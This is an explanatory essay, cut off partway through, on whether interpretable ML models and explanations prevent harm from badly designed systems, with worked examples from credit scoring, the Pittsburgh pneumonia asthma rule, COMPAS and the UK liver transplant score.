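# Whether interpretable and explainable models reduce harm from badly designed machine learning systems

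## Interpretable models, explanations and the ways a badly designed model harms people

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to past cases and applies it to new ones. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, hospitals to estimate which patients will deteriorate, welfare offices to choose whom to investigate, and carmakers to steer and brake cars. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. One reason people want it is safety, because someone who can see how a model works may find its flaws before they hurt anyone.

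That argument has had some practical influence. Two American statutes require lenders to explain credit decisions, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach report in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that the financial industry therefore relies mainly on models simple enough to be understood without a separate explanation. It is harder to establish whether interpretable models and added explanations prevent harm. That depends on the kind of model, the flaw in its design, and who is examining it.

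### A scoring model and a policy

A scoring model takes a table with one row per person and one column per feature (an input such as age or income). From each row it computes an estimate of the target, the quantity its designers trained it to predict. Logistic regression, an old statistical method still common in medicine and lending, does this with a weighted sum. Suppose a lender fits one to its past loans, with repayment as the target, and obtains

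z = −1 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

where income is in thousands of euros a month and missed payments cover the past year. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability of repayment. Take an applicant who earns 3,000 euros, has two missed payments on file and has held her job for four years. Her z is −1 + 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.4 = −0.7, and p is about 0.33. A lender that approves only applicants above 0.5 refuses her.

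Anyone with a calculator can trace that refusal. Each missed payment lowers z by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of repayment by about 0.45. If one of her two missed payments is a clerical mistake, correcting it raises z to 0.1 and p to 0.52, which is enough for approval. But no one can tell from the formula whether the lender recorded past repayments correctly, whether past applicants resemble present ones, or whether 0.5 is a sensible cut-off.

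Tabular data is easier to interpret than images in one respect, because its features have names. A loan officer can check the weight on missed payments against experience, which nobody can do for the weight on a single pixel. But columns also overlap, which makes their weights harder to interpret. Suppose the lender adds a column for monthly salary deposits, which equals income for nearly every applicant. The fitted model might now put 0.5 on income and 0 on deposits, 0.25 on each, or 0.9 on income and −0.4 on deposits, and the scores would hardly change. The way weight is divided between correlated features can be close to arbitrary. Someone reading the third version might take the negative weight for a fault, while someone reading the first might conclude that deposits have no bearing on repayment.

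A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. A programmer may write it by hand, or a computer may learn it through reinforcement learning, which trains by reward. Its inputs often have names too, such as speed or blood pressure, but each action changes the next situation the policy meets. For example, a rule might raise a drug dose by 5 per cent every hour that a patient's blood pressure stays below a limit. No single increase looks alarming, but after twelve such hours the dose is 80 per cent higher. An explanation of any one increase ("pressure was low") would be true but of little use, because the fault appears only to someone who follows the rule through many steps, including situations that its own earlier actions caused.

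### Reading a model and reading an account of it

An interpretable model is one whose computation a person can read. Examples include the lender's formula, a short list of rules, and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one learned curve per feature. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that people should use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, usually because the model is too complicated to read. One common form, feature attribution, divides credit for one prediction among the features, often using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Another, the counterfactual explanation, describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change.

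Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. The paper associates interpretability with how a model reached a decision and explainability with why.

Explanations can also be global, describing the whole model, or local, describing one decision. The lender's formula does both. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach point out that most post hoc methods are local. A mistake that affects a whole group may stand out in a curve that covers everybody, but a person reading local explanations has to notice a pattern across many of them, and a refused applicant sees only her own.

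Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. A readable model is trivially faithful because it is its own explanation. A post hoc explanation can be unfaithful and still convince people. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. They also describe a problem that faithfulness alone does not solve. A bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request, but withholds a counterfactual that is equally true of the model, that she would have got the loan had she been a man.

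Even a complete and faithful explanation of a model's decision covers less than many readers want to know. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The explanation covers only the first question, because a model may use a feature that is correlated with repayment in the data but doesn't cause anyone to repay.

### Design faults

A design fault is a mistake in the target, labels, data, threshold or manner of use that makes a system harmful even though it works as built. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) sort the sources of harm by the stage of development where they arise, and object to the habit of blaming everything on "biased data". The list below uses their examples of grades, diagnoses and Boston.

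- Wrong target: a university wants successful students and trains its model to predict grade averages, which miss other kinds of success.
- Biased labels: a model learns who has an illness from who received a diagnosis, although doctors more often misdiagnose women when the symptom is self-reported pain.
- Training data shaped by past treatment: a hospital once gave a group of patients poor care, and a model fitted to its records marks new patients from that group as poor prospects.
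- A changed population: a model fitted to people in Boston scores people in Indianapolis.
- Badly coded missing values: a database stores an unknown income as zero, and the model treats the applicant as penniless.
- A wrong threshold: a school accuses every student whose estimated chance of having cheated exceeds 30 per cent.
- No appeal: a lender's file contains a missed payment that never happened, and the applicant has no means of getting it corrected.

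The effect of the missing-value fault is easy to calculate from the lender's formula. An applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month, has missed no payments and has been in the job for four years has a repayment probability of 0.71. If the income is left blank and stored as zero, the probability falls to 0.35 and the lender refuses a good customer, even though every weight in the formula is still reasonable.

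Different faults need different repairs, so it matters to know which fault is present. Suresh and Guttag imagine a developer whose hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. Collecting many more records of women doesn't help, because the labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings have the same bias. They also describe harm that arises only in use, such as when courts use a tool built to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI projects, adds the drift from assistive to autonomous use, in which a score meant as advice is treated as the decision.

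Some of these faults may be visible to someone who inspects the model. For example, biased labels can produce a weight with a surprising sign. A wrong target is harder to find this way, because the weights may all be correct for predicting that target.

### Error, harm and the people on each side

Every predictive model makes errors, and many of them are nobody's fault. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a decision can be correct. A lending decision is normatively correct if it matches the truth about the applicant, such as that she would have repaid. It is epistemically correct if it follows from applying the lender's chosen threshold τ to the true probability that someone with her features would repay. If a third of people with her features would repay, refusing all of them is epistemically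 correct at τ = 0.5, even though a third of those refused would have repaid. No explanation removes such errors. On this account, the lender makes an ethical decision about how many errors to accept, and of which kind, when it sets τ.

A system harms people when it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, and even an accurate model can do this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to cut back because of the side effects. The centre fits a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the centre now treats only them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn radiotherapy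 from the patients who benefited from it.

A made-up example shows why the usual check misses this. The two groups are equal in size, and when everyone gets treatment, 60 per cent of the slow group and 40 per cent of the fast group survive six months. A standard measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counted as half. Here it is 0.60. After the change, the slow group's survival stays at 60 per cent and the fast group's drops to 25. The AUC rises to 0.68, so the model looks better even though patients have died sooner. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. A model that helps patients can also look less accurate. If doctors treat the patients at highest predicted risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, the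 predicted heart attacks do not occur and the model's accuracy falls. An outcome test, which checks a model's outputs against what really happened, can therefore mislead unless it also compares how patients fared before and after the change.

Nor would reading the model have helped. Its one curve shows that slow tumour growth goes with longer survival, and any oncologist would agree.

People depend on a system either as operators or as affected people. Operators, such as doctors, caseworkers and drivers, act on the system's output. Affected people, such as patients, claimants and pedestrians, are those the system makes decisions about or acts on. Operators see many cases and can often override the system, but they usually bear little of the harm. Affected people bear it, see only their own case and may not know that a model was used.

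### From explanation to prevented harm

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability research should be judged by what it enables people to do. It calls work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. Such work can vary in concreteness (how exactly it specifies the action) and validation (whether anyone has shown that the action helps). The paper is about deep neural networks, but the same test can easily be applied to a credit score. Interpretability research does not reliably pass this test. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

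The paper also sets out who can act on what, roughly as follows.

| Audience | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Change the training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis down to single data points |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the reasoning; refine workflows | Explanations in terms of their own field |
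| End users | Trust or override an output | A short rationale in human terms, and controls |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance | Summaries of the whole system |

The end users in this scheme are operators, such as clinicians. The refused applicant has no row, and people in her position come up only in a discussion of earlier research on how to obtain a different outcome next time. Her needs also differ from an operator's. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods, even combined with her sound intuitions, can show only that the model errs somewhere near her case. She needs stronger evidence to overturn her own refusal, such as a wrong entry in her file, a relevant fact that the lender ignored, or an equally good model that would have approved her.

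An explanation prevents harm only if five conditions hold. It must reveal the fault, and someone must look at the explanation, recognise the fault, have the power to correct it, and act before the system hurts people. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time.

The radiotherapy model fails at the first step because its display contains nothing wrong. When a display does show a fault, the person overseeing the model may not be paying attention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, count self-control among the conditions for effective oversight, and give the example of a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that the mind wanders. An attentive person may still lack the knowledge to recognize the fault. Paterakis and colleagues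 describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have explained the model, while the road-safety managers or clinicians who receive it want to know whether the data are sound and what would happen if they intervened. Expertise in machine learning doesn't guarantee that a person will recognize a fault either. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach and their collaborators found that data scientists often over-trusted and misused tools meant to help them understand models.

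Power is a separate condition from knowledge. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's objections by default. Lack of power may even make people feel they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Sterz and colleagues also require fitting intentions, which people with plenty of power can lack. The bank that hides the counterfactual about gender, for example, understands its model well enough but lacks fitting intentions.

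Whether people can prevent harm from a model's mistake depends largely on what kind of account of the model they have and when they get it. A developer can read a lender's scoring formula before the lender applies it to anyone. An explanation in a refusal letter comes after the decision, so at best it can help the applicant reverse the refusal or protect later applicants. When a model controls braking or steering, an injury may follow a visible mistake within a second or two, too soon for anyone to read an explanation.

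## A pneumonia risk model that treated asthma as protective

A standard example in favour of interpretable models comes from a University of Pittsburgh project in the 1990s. American hospitals admitted patients with pneumonia more than 900,000 times in 1987, and the project's doctors and computer scientists wanted to find out which patients could safely stay at home. They used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma. The outcome to predict was death in hospital, which happened to about 11 per cent of the patients.

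In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a set of rules and a neural network with about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues called such networks black boxes because it is hard to inspect what they have learned or to add medical expertise to them.

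### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the two programs that produced the rules. The first generated many plausible rules, for example that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. The second chose the subset that made the least costly mistakes on the training data. The researchers could make it more cautious by raising the cost of labelling as low-risk a patient who then died. The clinicians wanted about 99 per cent of the patients labelled low-risk to survive. At a cost ratio of 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died.

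On one of the project's datasets, the program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and probably came in sooner. Early and aggressive treatment would explain why they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the model to judge risk might have sent them home without that treatment.

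Testing the model on held-out patients could not have exposed this problem, because the same hospitals had treated those patients the same way. Predicting low risk for the asthmatics among them would therefore have been correct.

The team then had to choose which model to use with patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural network was the most accurate candidate, and that the team assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that fault, for example by retraining the network without the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might, for instance, rate pregnant women as low-risk because doctors treat them with special care. So the team chose logistic regression. That model had also given asthma a protective weight, but they could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive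 number.

The fault could also be found without reading the rule. Ambrosino and colleagues warned in their paper that the database contained only inpatients, so any model fitted to it relies on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. The rule did make the problem concrete by identifying a group of patients who might be sent home because of the model. Someone still had to pick that rule out, and the rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested contained between 90 and 427 rules each.

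### From weights to curves

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a GAM. Its general form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here E[y] is the expected value of the target, which equals the probability of death, p, when death is coded as 1 and survival as 0. The link function g turns p into log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that converts one feature's value into points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

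Some effects depend on two features at once. Among patients with cancer the youngest were at the highest risk, for example, whereas among patients without cancer the risk rose with age. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of features and called the result a GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can read each pairwise term as a heat map with one feature along each side.

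The program builds the curves from very small decision trees. It starts with flat curves, fits a single-feature tree to the model's remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree to the feature's curve, and repeats this many times across all the features. Caruana and colleagues ran the process on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The curves have wide error bars where the results differed across resamples. To find pairs of features, the program searched the errors that remained after it built the single-feature curves, and it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern form of the method. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), Microsoft Research developed it, and it is available in the open-source package InterpretML.

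The model adds each term to a baseline score of −2.2, which corresponds to an average risk of death of about 10 per cent. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by 2.7. The age term is −0.25 for patients under 50, zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. For a patient whose other terms add up to zero, the risk is about 8 per cent at 45 and 14 per cent at 86.

Caruana and colleagues compared the methods by AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived. They did the same on a second, much larger hospital dataset, where the models predicted readmission within 30 days.

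| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The margins for pneumonia are small, and part of the lead over logistic regression comes from finer-grained inputs. The logistic regression used age bands and other coarse ranges that medical experts had drawn up in the 1990s. When Caruana and colleagues gave their own model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

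The readmission model is harder to read because it has 4,456 terms. Rather than go through them all, Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Even a GA2M provides only local explanations when it is read this way.

### Other suspicious terms

The GA2M for pneumonia again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and get more of it. Caruana believes that the neural network from the 1990s had learned these other patterns too, and that the team missed them then because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. The rule learner would therefore have revealed only some of the neural network's faults.

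The heart rate curve revealed a different kind of fault. It was high for very slow and very fast heart rates and flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute, the range most people fall in. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patients in that range and that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Cooper and colleagues had explained in a 1997 footnote that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. If a hospital had entered real heart rates, the model would have scored most of its patients using a part of the curve that was not based on any data.

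Someone reading the curves could find this problem without any theory of pneumonia. It is fairly simple to fix, because a hospital can convert normal readings to zero before scoring patients, but the asthma term is harder to correct.

### Deleting a term and redrawing it

Caruana and colleagues say a person can edit the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma adds to the score. Suppose the term is worth −0.3 (an invented figure) and an asthmatic patient's total score is −2.2, which is a risk of 10 per cent. Deleting the term raises her score to −1.9 and her risk to 13 per cent. Redrawing it as +0.3 raises her risk to 17 per cent. Whether she gets a hospital bed could depend on that choice. The data can't be used to decide which edit is right, because they include no asthmatics whom doctors left at home, and researchers can't ethically withhold treatment to find out. The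 edited term is therefore a medical judgement entered by hand, though it looks the same as the terms the program estimated.

The timing of the edit also matters. If someone drops the asthma column and fits the model again, other features will absorb part of the pattern. Suppose the full model gives asthma −0.6 and wheezing +0.2, and that half of the wheezing patients have asthma while almost none of the others do. Without the asthma column, the wheezing term would drop to roughly 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, and wheezing would appear to protect people. The Pittsburgh data also include each patient's number of diseases, which could absorb part of the pattern because asthma adds to the count. Caruana therefore advises keeping features like asthma in the data during training and editing their terms afterwards. This reduces the problem but may not eliminate it, because training can still put some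 of the effect of intensive care into other terms.

Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, but it took doctors to explain why the pattern might be real and why it was dangerous. The fault was also unusually easy to see because the asthma term had the wrong sign. Suppose diabetes doubled the odds of death for patients at home but multiplied them by only 1.2 for patients who got good hospital care. The diabetes term would still have the right sign, so no reader would object, but it would badly understate the risk of sending a diabetic patient home.

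A reader can't tell whether the asthma term is a fault without knowing what the model's owner will do with the score. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to know how much money to set aside for patients who survive. Asthmatics do survive more often under existing care, so the unedited model is more useful to the insurer.

The pneumonia team could see the fault, had doctors examining it, and had the power to choose another model before the first one reached a patient. Other teams have had less success with readable models. The fault in a regression that Britain used to allocate donor livers stayed hidden, and an EBM that Amsterdam tried out on welfare applications still failed in use.

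Nobody knows how much harm the team prevented, because the trial with the neural network never took place. The models were meant to help doctors who were unsure where to treat a patient, and a doctor who knew that asthma was dangerous might have ignored the advice. A readable rule did eventually reach practice. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, sorted patients into five risk classes, using data on the same number of inpatients, 14,199. According to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, American guidelines now prefer the resulting Pneumonia Severity Index for deciding who needs a hospital bed. The index assigns the two lowest-risk classes to treatment at home.

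### Rudin's argument and the recidivism score

The Pittsburgh team gave up its most accurate model because nobody could interpret it. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recommends interpretable models more generally and argues that choosing them usually doesn't reduce accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful features and have been prepared properly, she argues, complex and simple models tend to perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and fitting the model again.

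Her first objection to post hoc explanations is that they cannot be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that was would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in places, and one that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that the explanation uses the same information as the model. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the available data. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions from race, and a defendant could then be told that he scored badly because he is black, although the first model never used race.

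Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules produced by a learning algorithm called CORELS from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models have similar true positive and false positive rates.

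The short list helps defendants because its errors and omissions are easier to spot. Rudin reports that typing errors in the inputs to COMPAS seem to be common and have sometimes determined bail decisions. A defendant can check an age and a count of offences far more easily than 130 factors. A judge can also see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

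But equal accuracy doesn't make either model good. Anyone reading the list's three rules can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record, and can object to it. But the rules don't show whether arrests are a fair measure of crime. If the police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, the target is wrong and the rules look no different. COMPAS is also an awkward example of an unreadable model, because, as Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand and its documentation suggests it is interpretable. Defendants can't read it because it is a trade secret, and simplifying the formula wouldn't change that.

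### The cost of giving up accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues the opposite for medicine. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his view that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor understands it.

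Small differences between the pneumonia models could matter. Cooper and colleagues measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive. Across the range they examined, the eight models' rates were within one percentage point of each other. If hospitals had kept 30 per cent of those 900,000 annual cases at home, one extra death per hundred of these patients would have meant 2,700 more deaths a year. The test was too small to rank the models reliably. Cooper and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference between logistic regression and another model would take about 450,000 cases on average. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later paper from the project, calls for models with the highest possible predictive performance.

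Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy on a test set is not the same as benefit to patients. Clinicians may refuse to use a system they can't understand, or may misread its output, in which case its extra accuracy doesn't help patients. Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that the trade-off is as real as London assumes.

The asthma rule suggests another reply to London, whose argument depends on accuracy at the task that matters. In Pittsburgh, that task was predicting who would do well at home, but the researchers could measure only how well a model predicted deaths among people in hospital. Learning the asthma pattern improved a model's score on that test, but relying on it to decide who went home would have hurt patients. Some of the neural network's lead may have come from similar patterns, though nobody knows how much. When the test does match the task, London's objection stands,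 and its strength depends on how much less accurate a readable model is.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

When Rudin wrote, the main competitors on tabular data were boosted trees and task-specific neural networks. They have since been joined by tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained neural networks that take the labelled rows of a new table as context and predict further rows without any training on that table. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared all these types on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. The table gives the average percentage of rows each model classified correctly. TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2 are foundation models, and CatBoost and XGBoost are boosted trees.

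| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TabPFNv2 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| XGBoost | 84.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

On three of the four collections, the EBM is within a percentage point of CatBoost, which supports Rudin's position in the comparison with boosted trees. The EBM trails the better foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression, which the Pittsburgh team chose, is another 4 to 8 points behind the EBM. Rudin could fairly answer that such a comparison fits every method to a fixed table and leaves out the rounds of reading and repair that she expects to produce the gains.

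The gap is wider when the target is a quantity. On 119 datasets with such targets, Eisenberg and colleagues found a typical error of 0.48 standard deviations of the target for TabICLv2, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.60 for the EBM.

Other comparisons also put foundation models ahead, though not for every kind of data. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 points more accurate than boosted trees, but that trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled datasets from a single field. Public leaderboards have changed quickly. They often use Elo ratings, which measure how often one method beats another, not by how much. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), the TabArena benchmark sets the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. When *TabArena* (2025) appeared, a tuned ensemble of boosted trees (LightGBM) was rated 1,532 and TabPFNv2 1,414. In the regression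 results of *TabAbax* (2026), the foundation model Kumo-Tabular is rated 2,395.

Eisenberg and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a foundation model to find past cases similar to each new one, then fits a weighted sum that makes the prediction. It comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. But the weights differ from case to case, so a doctor has no single asthma term to find and correct. The weights also do not explain how the foundation model chose the similar cases.

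On some medical data, the choice of model barely affects accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an AUC of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. These differences are well within the study's preset margin of 0.005. Scoring 88,413 people took the EBM a tenth of a second and TabICL about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The paper attributes reported accuracy to target leakage, in which some inputs reveal the outcome being predicted, as a drug would if doctors prescribed it only after the diagnosis. A hospital with similar data loses no measurable accuracy by choosing the EBM, and its doctors can check the model's curves for an input that predicts the disease suspiciously well.

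## The UK liver transplant score that favoured older patients

The Pittsburgh team could see that its regression treated asthma as protective, and could correct it. Since 2018 Britain has ranked patients for donor livers with a score that also comes from regressions, but two faults in it still affected patients. The score gave young adults low priority even when they were as ill as older people, and it treated liver cancer as if it helped people survive the wait for a transplant.

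NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, used to offer livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the patient in greatest need. In March 2018 it began offering many livers to named patients on a national list. Its public description of the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, lists the aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

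### Two predictions and a difference

The Transplant Benefit Score combines two predictions. One regression, called M1, estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list. Another, M2, estimates how long the same patient would survive with the particular liver on offer. Both stop counting after five years, so the score is

expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

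If M1 predicts that a patient will live for 400 of those days and M2 predicts 1,600, the patient's score is 1,200. When a liver becomes available, a computer scores every patient on the list who has a compatible blood group and weighs within 20 kg of the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

M1 and M2 are Cox regressions, a standard method for survival times. A Cox regression starts from a baseline curve S₀(t), the share of reference patients still alive after time t, and adjusts it for each patient:

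S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each weight b gives a hazard ratio, exp(b), that multiplies the risk of dying at any moment. If 80 per cent of reference patients survive a year, a patient with twice their risk has a 64 per cent chance of surviving it, because 0.8² = 0.64. A hazard ratio above 1 means a higher risk and one below 1 means a lower risk, so in principle a doctor can check the direction of each one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper for the committee that oversees liver allocation, lists all the hazard ratios.

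Past treatment also affected the data for M1. Hospitals had generally given livers to the patients in greatest need, so many of the sickest left the waiting list before they could die on it. Ignoring this would have made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians therefore gave extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. Someone with a one-in-four chance of still waiting would count about four times. This correction made the estimates very uncertain.

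### Counting only five years

Two hypothetical patients, aged 30 and 65, would both die within five years without a transplant. The 30-year-old would live 2.5 years on average without a transplant and 35 years with one. The 65-year-old would live 1 year on average without a transplant and 15 years with one. Most people survive the first five years after the operation, so each patient can expect to live about 4.5 of those years.

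| Expected years of life | Age 30 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 2.5 | 1 |
| With a transplant, whole life | 35 | 15 |
| Gain over a whole life | 32.5 | 14 |
| With a transplant, first five years only | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gain over five years | 2 | 3.5 |

The younger patient gains more than twice as much over a lifetime, but the older patient gains more over five years and so gets the liver. The 30-year-old could match that five-year gain only if her condition worsened until she, too, had a year to live.

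Scores for real patients are similar. In 2024 researchers calculated them for 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. All were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, and the researchers used representative synthetic data for the remaining inputs. The table gives medians. UKELD is the British measure of liver disease severity, which doctors calculate from blood tests.

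| Median | Age 25–49 | Age 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Disease severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were also equally ill by the American and continental European measures. Their predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant but only 26 days with one, so nearly all of the gap in the score comes from M1. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while still too healthy to qualify for the list (UKELD below 49), whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high.

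The age gap in M1 and the five-year limit are separate problems. Younger people may survive longer with the same blood results, although the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data could make M1 inaccurate. Even if M1 is accurate, the limit excludes from the score the decades of extra life that would otherwise count in a young patient's favour.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that M2 hardly influences the ranking, because it gives nearly everyone about 4.5 years. The score therefore mostly measures how soon people would die without a transplant. Ranking patients by urgency is a defensible policy, but it is close to what the old system did, and NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the new score to take benefit into account as well.

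The designers chose five years because they lacked longer follow-up data. This makes the five-year period a wrong target, like the health costs that an American hospital tool predicted instead of illness. The fault can occur even if every hazard ratio in M1 and M2 is correct, so a person could approve every weight and still miss it.

### Cancer as an apparent advantage

The other fault arose from how the models worked together. The statisticians had fitted the original M1 separately to 660 patients with liver cancer and 3,859 without, so cancer had no hazard ratio. Instead, a cancer diagnosis moved the patient to a regression with a different baseline curve and different weights.

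Someone reading the cancer model on its own would have found nothing odd about its tumour effects. The hazard ratio was 1.21 both for each extra centimetre of tumour and for having two tumours instead of one. Neither effect was statistically significant, but both were in the direction a doctor would expect.

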